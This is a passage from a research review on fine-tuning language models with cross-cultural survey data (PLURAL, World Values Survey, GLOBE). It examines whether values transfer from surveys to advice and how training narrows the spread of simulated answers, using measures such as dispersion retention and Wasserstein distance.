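The team used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, with about 18,000 triplets per country. This experiment can show that values carry over from a survey to advice, but not that values learned from consensus data also do, because each model was trained on one country's data rather than on judgments that several countries share.

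The test was based on GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies that scores each society on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and planning for the future. An existing benchmark has 100 dilemmas for each dimension. One is about whether bonuses should depend on merit or be equal for everyone. GPT-5 Mini rated every answer from 1 to 7. The error for a country is the gap between the average rating of the model's answers and the country's GLOBE score, averaged over the nine dimensions.

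Training reduced the error in all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). The abstract calls the 27.7% a gain over strong baselines, but it is measured against Llama before training. The stronger alternatives were telling the original Llama the user's country, which cut the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and giving it the country's actual GLOBE scores, which often didn't help at all.

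Averaged over the five countries, the models improved on seven of the nine dimensions. They got worse on humane orientation and barely changed on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training makes the models less likely to give advice that treats men and women unequally, even for countries whose scores reflect unequal treatment. The gains were also smaller for two Qwen models, whose errors fell by 6.7% and 6.0%. The team tested these two models only on Brazil.

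Some of the improvement could have come from training on any advice that takes a side. The team tested this for India by running the same two-stage process on Indian personas that a language model had invented without survey answers. With about 5,000 examples each, the persona data reduced the error by 7.0% and the survey-based data by 18.1%, so the real survey answers evidently added useful information that the invented personas lacked.

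It is less clear whether the models learned what distinguishes one country from another. The GLOBE profiles of the five countries are 0.494 apart on average, but the five trained models are only 0.089 apart, so the models kept about 18% of the variation. For India, training lowered the error by 0.361, from 1.304 to 0.943. If the Indian model is about as far from the others as the average, using another country's model for India would add at most 0.089 to the error, which would preserve at least three quarters of the improvement.

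Most of the improvement may therefore come from a shift that data from any of the five countries would produce. That would be encouraging for consensus training if the shift reflected values that all five share and Llama's defaults lack. But the models might instead have learned a common style of argument that happens to bring GPT-5 Mini's ratings closer to the GLOBE scores. PLURAL includes data from the United States, so the team could train an American model and score it against India. If it did nearly as well as the Indian model, shared non-Western values would be an unlikely explanation.

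The remaining error is also large. The Indian model's distance from India is 0.943, almost twice the average distance between pairs of the five countries. Part of this error may come from the measure, because a rating of 5 for a chatbot's answer doesn't necessarily mean the same as an average of 5 among managers filling in a questionnaire.

### What people in India, Brazil and Japan thought

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare answers without knowing which model had written them. Each participant saw two answers to each of ten dilemmas and chose the answer "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant picked the PLURAL model's answer.

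| Comparison | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Llama before training | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Against Llama trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

Neither result for Brazil is statistically distinguishable from an even split, nor is the overall result against Community Alignment, the five-country preference dataset. The Community Alignment models were trained on two to three times as many examples. On the GLOBE dilemmas, that training helped moderately for India and not at all for Brazil. The evidence for an advantage from PLURAL's survey-based data is therefore fairly good for India and weak for Brazil.

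The human results matter more than the GLOBE scores because GPT-5 Mini was both the judge and one of the three models that wrote the training data. The team found that GPT-5 Mini's ratings agreed closely with those of two stronger models, but models can make the same mistakes. The human and model judgments also differed on where training had worked. Error fell least for Japan, yet Japanese judges favoured the trained model almost as often as Indian judges did.

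But the judges saw only 36 of the 900 dilemmas (4%), the ones on which GPT-5 Mini's scores for the two models differed most. This selection doesn't favour either model, and it makes a small experiment more sensitive, but the 66% describes only those dilemmas. On a typical dilemma, the two answers would be more alike, and people's choices would probably be closer to even.

In India and Brazil, the judges were also mostly young men, and more than three quarters of the Indian judges were under 30. Asking judges what is typical of their country reduces the effect of their own opinions, but it may reward stereotypes. One Japanese judge explained that society there emphasises harmony, while they personally cared more about individual expression. The team also asked judges which answer they personally agreed with, but left those results out because the sample was too small to estimate national views.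 The question about personal agreement is more useful for consensus training, which aims to produce advice that people in several countries would accept.

### Lowering one value at a time

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled experiment, which changed a model's ratings of a single value and checked whether its moral judgments also changed. The researchers wrote 594 short descriptions of the ten basic values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, achievement and conformity, and had three models rate each description from 1 to 6. For each value, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to rate descriptions of that value 1 and keep its original ratings for the rest. They trained a control copy the same way, but with all the original ratings.

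Judged by a survey test, the training worked well. On descriptions left out of training, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.26 to 2.57 points, while ratings of other values moved by 0.18 to 0.56.

The team next used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the poster. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdict that a strong or weak commitment to that value would favour. Human reviewers mostly found the labels reasonable.

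The score measures how far the model's probabilities moved in the expected direction. Moving one percentage point from one verdict to its opposite counts as 2.

| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
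| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| **Weighted average** | **5.1** | **10.6** | **18.5** |

Five of the seven values transferred in all three models. But an average of 5.1 is equivalent to moving only about 2.5 percentage points from one verdict to the other, and an average of 18.5 is equivalent to moving about nine. Qwen's average depends heavily on security and would be 9.5 without it. The three models had changed their survey ratings by similar amounts, so it would have been hard to predict from a survey test how differently their judgments would change.

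Conformity failed to transfer in every model, although its survey ratings had fallen. Nie and colleagues found that about three quarters of its descriptions used words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" and "rules". When they rewrote the descriptions as things a person actively does, conformity's scores rose to between 2.0 and 3.6. Rewriting self-direction, benevolence and universalism with words of restraint reduced transfer in all three models. For Qwen, the universalism score fell from 14.6 to −11.8.

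This could be a problem for training data drawn from existing agreement, because that data would probably consist largely of prohibitions. A developer might get more transfer by rewording the statement that violence is never justifiable as an example about settling a quarrel peacefully, if people in each country accept the new wording.

Training models to rate a value 6 had much less effect than training them to rate it 1, probably because they already rated most values highly. Consensus training would mostly reinforce the models' existing judgments, so it might not change their advice much either.

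In a set of text-based games, lowering achievement reduced all three models' scores, while lowering power had mixed effects. The achievement descriptions were about something close to winning points, but the power descriptions were about things like wealth and reputation, not the harmful power-seeking that the games record.

Nie and colleagues used no country's data and chose the new ratings themselves, so their study is evidence about how survey training transfers, not about any kind of consensus training. The models also picked from fixed verdicts or actions rather than writing advice.

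### What survey answers alone fail to teach

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on World Values Survey answers for ten cultures. They defined each culture by language and used one or two countries to represent it. They adapted the method of *CultureLLM*, but also tested every culture's model on every culture's data, a comparison that *CultureLLM*'s main results don't include. The models had to decide whether texts were offensive, which tests practical judgment but not advice.

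With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, only the Chinese and Spanish models did best on their own culture's texts, though every model should have if it had learned something specific to its culture. The Spanish model was best on eight of the ten cultures, and on Arabic texts the Arabic model scored less than half as well as the Spanish one.

WVS training also cut the share of invalid responses from 21.2% to 10.8%, but average performance still fell, from 30.0 to 28.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The average general knowledge score also fell slightly, from 45.4 to 42.8.

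Adilazuarda and colleagues then added stories from NormAd, a dataset about everyday etiquette in different countries. In one story, a woman texts a friend before visiting and asks when she should leave, and the question is whether she behaved acceptably. Combining the survey answers with the stories raised Llama's performance on offensive texts from 29.6 to 40.9, averaged over three runs. Gemma improved by less than a point, and Qwen got slightly worse.

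The team also concludes that stories make the models more culturally distinct. Its measure divides each model's score on its own culture by the best score any of the ten models got on that culture, then averages the results. Llama's average rose from 0.76 to 0.89. But ten identical models would average 1, so a high average alone doesn't show that the models are distinct. In the detailed scores for the version trained with stories, only the Spanish model was the best on its own culture. The stories probably improved the weaker models without making each one a specialist in its own culture.

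In the same study, one Llama model trained on the pooled WVS answers of all ten cultures averaged 34.6, compared with 28.0 for the separate models, and did better on nine of the ten. Li and colleagues had found the opposite with GPT-3.5. The pooled model had more training data in total, though, and for the version of Llama without chat training the two approaches were nearly equal (27.4 and 27.2). Pooling at least didn't cause a general loss on this practical task.

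### From a questionnaire to a real situation

Survey answers may be a poor guide to advice partly because people themselves don't apply their general values in a fixed order. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re³Culture, a dataset covering 924 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in value questionnaires, then chose realistic dilemmas that they considered important and distinctive in their culture. For each dilemma, they ranked the values that mattered and wrote an answer.

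The researchers took pairs of values that a participant had ranked differently in a dilemma and checked whether the participant's questionnaire answers put them in the same order. They did about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true agreement is probably somewhat higher, because GPT-5.4 had to sort concrete concerns such as "protecting people's privacy" into ten broad values, and any errors would pull the figure towards 50%. Even so, a model that reproduced someone's questionnaire answers perfectly might predict little about how that person would settle a particular dilemma.

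Priorities also depended on the subject. Participants gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction on law and social justice, but on personal life choices they gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity. A survey average would give the same balance in both cases.

PLURAL's results don't contradict this, because its tests compare country averages, in which much of the variation between people and situations cancels out. A model can move towards a country's average and still give a person advice that doesn't suit them.

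Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned 22 versions of Qwen3.5-27B. Each version was trained for one of the four countries on one of six existing data sources, which included WVS answers, synthetic questions and answers, and chatbot responses that local people had rated highly. The models came closer to participants' values when prompted to answer as someone from the country, but a substantial gap remained between the models and random subsets of the participants.

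This comparison is demanding because each subset consisted of people from the same sample it was compared with. The training sets were also small, with 222 to 2,060 examples. The result is still a reason not to use such models in place of people when collecting consensus data. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.5, role-play prompts improved the match on one of the questionnaires but did not consistently improve it on the dilemmas.

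The participants' value rankings carried over from one scenario to another to some extent. Rankings were most alike when the scenarios concerned the same topic and the people came from the same culture. So someone's ranking for a dilemma about caring for parents is a better guide to their ranking for another family dilemma than for one at work. The team didn't train a model on these rankings, so it is still unknown whether a model would generalise in the same way.

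Yao and colleagues argue for collecting ranked values because people choose between chatbot answers for many reasons besides their values. In 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects from the PRISM dataset, only 11.4% of people's written explanations of their choices mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. This may help explain why Community Alignment, which also records choices between answers, did worse than PLURAL.

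People can also give the same answer for different reasons. Two Singaporeans thought that neighbours shouldn't press each other to set their air conditioning to 25°C to save energy during a heatwave. One ranked educating people and using resources wisely highest, while the other ranked freedom of choice highest. They might well disagree about whether the government should impose a limit. A consensus dataset that records only their shared answer gives a model no way to predict such a disagreement.

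### Which kinds of data carried over

Training on survey answers transferred most clearly to written advice when Agarwal and colleagues had rewritten the answers as advice. Training on bare ratings changed moral verdicts in most cases, but the size of the change depended on the model and the wording. Training on bare WVS answers did little to improve judgments of offensive language, and adding stories helped mainly one model. In the Singapore subgroup study, gains on survey questions carried over only partly to open-ended text. The experiments used different models and tests, so comparisons between them are tentative, but they suggest that training examples should resemble the conversations a developer wants to change.

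All of this evidence except the pooled Llama model concerns single-culture training or artificial ratings. None of these studies tested whether judgments that countries already share, or compromises they negotiate, lead to better advice.

PLURAL's data would make such a test fairly easy to set up, since every triplet comes from a known survey answer and all 20 countries have the same question groups. A developer could train one model on the triplets that express answers most people in every country gave, and another on a random selection of the same size. Judges from several countries would then read both models' advice on randomly chosen dilemmas and say which they would accept for themselves. People from each country would also need to check the reasons that the language model added to the triplets with shared answers.

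## Checking whether differences between people have been erased

A model can match a country's average answer while assigning the same answer to everyone there. Tests that compare averages or count correct predictions won't detect this. This matters for consensus training because a model that learns one widely accepted answer may also learn that nobody disagrees with it.

### Two measures of spread

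*Dispersion retention* is the standard deviation of a model's answers divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. A value of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and 0 means they don't vary at all.

*Wasserstein-1 distance* measures how far apart two sets of answers are. It is the smallest average number of points that the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match people's, so a perfect match has a distance of 0.

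Suppose ten people answer a question on a ten-point scale. Six choose 1 and four choose 6, which gives an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.45. Here is how three models would score:

| Model's answers | Correct predictions | Dispersion retention | Wasserstein-1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 60% | 0 | 2.0 |
| Six 1s and four 6s, given to people at random | 52% on average | 1 | 0 |
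| 5 for those who chose 1, and 10 for those who chose 6 | 0% | 1 | 4.0 |

The model that always answers 1 makes the most correct predictions, although its answers have no spread. Four of its ten answers would have to move five points each to match the population, so its distance is 4 × 5 / 10 = 2. Guessing at random in the right proportions reproduces the population exactly but is correct less often (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%). The last model's answers are spread by the right amount but are in the wrong place on the scale, so dispersion retention needs to be used with a second measure.

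### How training narrowed the answers

Rojin Ziaei used both measures in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, with World Values Survey (WVS) data from 12 countries. Five were WEIRD countries: Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The others were Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

The training data covered 15 questions on subjects such as divorce, happiness and trust in neighbours. The test used 10,000 pairs, each matching a respondent with one of six other questions. These were about the importance of family, women as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in government, homosexuality, and wife-beating. For each pair, the model received a persona of about 60 words and predicted the number that person had chosen.

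Ziaei trained on pooled answers from individual people. SFT used each respondent's own answer as the target. DPO used that answer as the preferred response and a different answer that someone else had given to the same question as the rejected one. Ziaei also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

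| Model | Accuracy | Dispersion retention | Wasserstein-1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B before instruction tuning | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3 70B after general SFT | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Tulu 3 70B after general DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| The same, after DPO on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B without survey training | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Qwen after SFT on the survey | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
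| Qwen after DPO on the survey | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen after GRPO, rewarded for accuracy | 38.6% | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The largest loss of spread came before any survey training. The SFT stage of Tulu 3's instruction tuning cut Llama's dispersion retention from 1.22 to 0.59 while raising accuracy by less than a point. The starting figure wasn't ideal either, because Llama's answers varied more than people's did and some of that variation was probably noise.

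DPO on the survey then produced the most accurate model in the study, with a dispersion retention of 0.50, meaning that its answers had half the standard deviation of people's answers. Ziaei calls this narrowing "consensus collapse", although the training data contained plenty of disagreement. The Wasserstein-1 distance fell from 0.69 to 0.55, so the model's answers moved closer to people's overall even as they became more alike.

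DPO tends to turn a narrow majority into a firm preference, which may explain part of the loss. Ziaei set β to 0.05, which allows large changes to the model. At that value, a 60/40 split between two answers would multiply the odds of the more common one by about 3,300 if training fully minimized the DPO loss. Ziaei stopped well before that point, after one pass through the data.

After DPO on the survey, Tulu kept 0.70 to 0.87 of the human spread in the WEIRD countries but only 0.11 in Nigeria and 0.16 in Ethiopia. Great Britain's 0.87 is inflated because the survey didn't ask about wife-beating there, and the model had no spread on that question in any other country. Counting that question as zero would lower the British figure to about 0.73.

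On wife-beating, the model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents in the other 11 countries, which was correct for 79% of them. But the average answer was 2.31 in Bangladesh, 2.23 in Nigeria and 3.44 in Kenya, where the standard deviation was 2.95. The model's answers show none of the disagreement among Kenyan respondents.

The uniform answer probably comes more from how developers had already trained Tulu and GPT-4o than from DPO. Ziaei suggests that DPO reinforced the socially desirable answer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also answered "never" for everyone without any survey training, and Qwen had a dispersion retention of 1.02 on this question after the same kind of DPO.

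The question about the importance of family is closer to what a consensus dataset would contain. Tulu predicted 88% of those answers correctly even though its dispersion retention was only 0.23, because losing the spread changes few answers when nearly everyone agrees.

### Why predictions vary less than people

Some narrowing is unavoidable when a model has to guess one person's answer from a short description. The variance of people's answers, which is the square of the standard deviation, has two parts:

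Total variance = variance between the averages for each persona + average variance among people with the same persona

Suppose half of a country's people have a "religious" persona and half a "secular" one. The religious people's answers average 3 and the secular people's average 5, so the variance between personas is 1. If the variance among people with the same persona is 8, the total is 9. If a model predicts each persona's average, its answers have a standard deviation of 1, compared with 3 for the people's answers, so its dispersion retention is 0.33. The model has used all the information in the persona, and the remaining variation depends on things the persona leaves out, such as upbringing and experience.

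Ziaei estimated this figure for each country from the WVS records. The table compares it with the spread that Tulu kept after DPO on the survey.

| Country | Tulu's dispersion retention | Retention when predicting each persona's average |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| United States | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Netherlands | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| China | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Indonesia | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Kenya | 0.25 | 0.33 |
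| Ethiopia | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Nigeria | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The model's answers varied more than six times as much for the Dutch as for Nigerians, relative to how much people's own answers varied in each country. Limited information can't explain this gap, because the personas contain about as much information about Nigerians as about Dutch people. For Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, the model didn't even use the differences that the personas contained.

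The high Western figures aren't necessarily a success, because a model can exceed the figure in the last column by exaggerating what a persona reveals. In the example above, answering 1 for every religious person and 7 for every secular one would give a dispersion retention of 1 but would replace the variety within each group with a stereotype.

Ziaei suspects that the model's original training data contained less about the countries that lost most, but did not measure this. Llama showed almost no gap between WEIRD and other countries before instruction tuning (1.21 and 1.22). After Tulu's first training stage, the figures were 0.81 and 0.43. Qwen's gap was never more than 0.08, so the problem depends on the model as well as the method. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports no consistent link between the variety of answers within a country and how accurately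 models simulate it, so countries don't seem to be harder to simulate simply because their people differ more from one another.

The standard SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the whole mix of answers, so Ziaei is not quite right that it pushes a model towards the average answer for each persona. The spread disappears when the model must give only its most likely answer, as in Ziaei's main tests. Even a model that had learned a 60/40 split perfectly would then give the majority answer every time.

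### Attempts to restore the spread

If the model's probabilities still contained the missing variety, drawing answers at random from them would restore it. Ziaei tested this by raising the temperature from 0, at which a model always gives its most likely answer, to 1. This made little difference to either model trained with DPO, so their probabilities must have narrowed too. Ziaei didn't run this test on Qwen after SFT or on the general versions of Tulu, so some of their apparent loss of variety could still come from always taking the most likely answer.

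| Attempted remedy | Accuracy | Dispersion retention | Wasserstein-1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 1, Tulu after survey DPO | 57.9% → 57.9% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.55 → 0.54 |
| Temperature of 1, Qwen after survey DPO | 53.1% → 52.7% | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| GRPO with a reward based on the distribution of answers, Qwen | 38.4% → 47.5% | 0.73 → 0.21 | 1.01 → 0.84 |
| Taking 5% of answers from Qwen, Tulu after survey DPO | 58.3% → 57.0% | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
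| Asking for percentages and drawing from them, GPT-4o | 51.2% → 39.5% | 0.61 → 1.34 | 0.63 → 0.57 |

The reward based on the distribution of answers made the problem much worse. Each answer's reward was the share of people in the country who gave it, divided by the share who gave the most common answer. With a 60/40 split, the common answer gets 1 and the other gets 0.67. A model that reproduces the split averages 0.87, while one that always gives the common answer gets 1, so training on this reward led the model to ignore the minority.

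Ziaei also mixed answers from two models, with about 95% from Tulu after survey DPO and the rest from Qwen. Ziaei calls Qwen "unaligned", but it had been instruction-tuned and lacked only the survey training. On the test pairs set aside for this experiment, dispersion retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria and from 0.18 to 0.26 for Ethiopia. Some of the added spread was probably error, because Qwen predicted only 18.5% of the answers on wife-beating correctly.

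The last remedy was to ask GPT-4o for the percentage of people who would choose each option, then draw one answer from those percentages. On wife-beating, this raised dispersion retention from 0 to 1.02. On the importance of family, where people mostly agree, it produced twice the human spread. Accuracy fell, but this is not a failure in itself, because drawing from even perfect percentages makes fewer correct predictions than always choosing the most common answer.

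### Training that keeps disagreement

Training on surveys doesn't have to narrow a model's answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small models on individual answers to three surveys, including the WVS. They measured how often two independent answers from a model to the same question match, and divided this by the rate for people. For example, if people split 60/40 on a question, two of them agree 52% of the time. If a model splits 90/10, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so the ratio is 1.58.

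Before training, three of the models had typical ratios between 2.0 and 2.9 on the WVS. With more than about 3,000 examples of ordinary SFT, all four models stayed within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys.

This is strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning inevitably erases differences, but the test was easier than Ziaei's. Skobelev and colleagues read the models' probabilities for every option instead of taking one answer, and they tested on the same questions used for training. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), fine-tuning on an earlier wave of a survey helped a model predict which questions would divide people most, but the model still underestimated how much people's answers would differ.

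Training on a small dataset can also reduce the variety in a model's answers. The one model that started with roughly human variety lost more than half of it early in its training on an American survey, and recovered only with more data. More data might not help with a consensus dataset, because if every answer is the agreed one, the model has no variety to learn from.

Reinforcement learning can also preserve disagreement if the reward and the method are both right. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 9B to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The reward for an answer was higher when more people in that country gave it, and lower when the model's other sampled answers were the same. On average, this reward is highest when the model gives each answer as often as people in that country do.

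Standard GRPO still failed because the model learned to give the most common answer nearly every time. With two samples per question, matching answers receive the same penalty. GRPO then subtracts the pair's average reward from each answer's reward, which cancels the penalty and leaves only the reward for popularity.

Gao and colleagues corrected this by crediting each answer with its effect on the reward of the whole group. They measured error by squaring the difference between the model's share and the human share for each option and summing the results. On 510 questions left out of training, standard GRPO raised the error from 0.20 to 0.49, while the corrected method lowered it to 0.08. Using eight samples per question reduced standard GRPO's error only to 0.18.

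For a developer who wants to preserve disagreement, the corrected method looks better than any of Ziaei's remedies, and it worked on the same base model. A simpler approach might also help. *Sample What You Say* (2026) studies models that can state a set of percentages but don't answer in those proportions. It reports that one to three hours of training on a graphics processor brought their answers substantially closer to the percentages they stated, including for opinions.

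A model can match the spread of human answers to each question and still not simulate realistic people, because people's answers to related questions tend to be correlated. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a finding that neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduces the correlations between World Values Survey answers.

### Whether lost spread is a fault in an assistant

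Tulu's answers about wife-beating are plainly a fault in a model meant to simulate populations. A charity planning a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya that used such a model to find out where attitudes need to change would conclude that every Kenyan already condemns such violence.

An assistant, by contrast, should say no every time a man asks whether he may hit his wife, wherever he lives. Nobody would benefit if the model sometimes said yes because some Kenyans do. A developer who trains a model on agreed judgments wants this consistency, so a dispersion retention of 0 in the model's own verdicts would mean the training had worked.

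Less varied answers can be better in other areas too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed an open model, Olmo 3, through several stages of training. On some tasks, nearly all the loss of variety came from errors disappearing, while on others most of it came from correct answers becoming more alike.

But people also ask assistants about other people. A nurse in Nairobi might want to know how many of her patients are likely to think a husband can be justified in beating his wife, and a woman might ask why her relatives tell her to put up with being beaten. A model that has learned that everyone condemns wife-beating would mislead them both.

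The example of wife-beating also makes uniform answers look easier to defend than they usually are. The model is right to condemn it because beating people is wrong, not because 79% of respondents said so. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, a model that always gave a country's most common answer would in some countries side with the majority against gay people. The pluralists' objection to using consensus as a target is much stronger for that question.

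A narrower range of answers after training is a fault when a model describes what people think, but not always when it gives its own judgment. A developer can test the two separately by asking the model whether wife-beating is justifiable, then asking it to predict how 1,000 Kenyans would answer. Consensus training should make the model's own answer firm without changing its predictions.

Ziaei's results don't show whether training on consensus data would erase differences between people, because they come from pooled data and from prompts that always asked for a particular person's answer. Consensus data might do less damage, since it omits contested questions and needn't include claims about individuals. But it might do more, since the model would see the same answer for every country and never see a dissenting one. Measuring dispersion retention on contested questions before and after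 consensus training would help show which is the case.

### DISCA: using disagreement without training

A developer can also leave the model's weights alone and adjust its decisions for each country. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, do this with a method called DISCA:

1. Four prompts based on WVS data describe a country's younger, middle-aged and older people, and its population as a whole.
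2. For each dilemma, a program records how strongly the model favours one option under each prompt, then averages the results.
3. The program searches for a small adjustment that suits all four personas, counting a loss to one of them more heavily than an equal gain to another. It searches twice and keeps less of the adjustment if the two results differ.
4. After 50 dilemmas, the program starts pulling each decision towards the average of its earlier decisions for that country.

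The team tested DISCA on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, such as the young or the old. For 20 countries, they compared the models' preferences on six such choices with those in a survey of millions of people. DISCA reduced the distance between the two by 10–24% for six models and by 3% for the smallest.

Disagreement contributed little to this result. In an earlier version of the paper, Huynh, Dao Sy and colleagues (2026) called disagreement within a country, "not consensus", the main signal for steering the model. In the later version, most of the gain comes from the average of the four personas and from the country's earlier decisions. Removing the adjustment in step 3 slightly improved the average result for all seven models. Giving DISCA another country's profile made its results only slightly worse on the two models tested this way, so much of the improvement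 isn't specific to the country.

DISCA also produces one decision per country, so it takes disagreement into account but doesn't preserve it. When Dao-Sy and colleagues tried to match the full range of answers to survey questions with several options, averaging the probabilities from the four personas worked better than DISCA. For example, if the personas give "yes" probabilities of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50%, which still shows that opinion is divided.

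### Value diversity across a group of agents

Differences can also disappear between countries. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu and colleagues propose measuring the *value diversity* of a group of agents, each of which answers 223 WVS questions as a person from a different country. For each pair of agents, they compare the answers as follows:

Distance = √(sum of squared differences between answers) / √(sum of squared maximum differences)

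Suppose two agents answer three questions on four-point scales. One gives 1, 2 and 4, and the other gives 1, 4 and 3. The differences are 0, 2 and 1, and each could have been as large as 3. The distance is √5 / √27 = 0.43, or 43 on a scale of 0 to 100. The group's diversity is the average distance over all pairs of agents.

The team tested 18 models with agents representing Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The most diverse group of agents, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.12 for diversity, compared with 44.07 for the people of those countries. The true gap may be larger, because random variation in the models' answers can add to their scores. Letting different agents use different models raised the best score by only 1.65 points. When agents saw one another's answers for one round, diversity fell by 1.27 points on average.

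Diversity had almost no correlation (−0.12) with how closely the agents matched their own countries. Agents can all be fairly close to their countries' answers but err in the same direction, which brings them closer to each other. A developer who checked only how closely each agent matched its country could miss this.

For the human score, Xu and colleagues reduced each country to its most common answers. A group of agents that always gave those answers would match the human score exactly, even though there would be no disagreement within any country. Value diversity therefore complements dispersion retention but can't replace it. Survey training can also change the two separately. Cao and colleagues found that training chat models on full WVS distributions, which are meant to preserve the disagreement within each country, made the models' answers more similar across countries.
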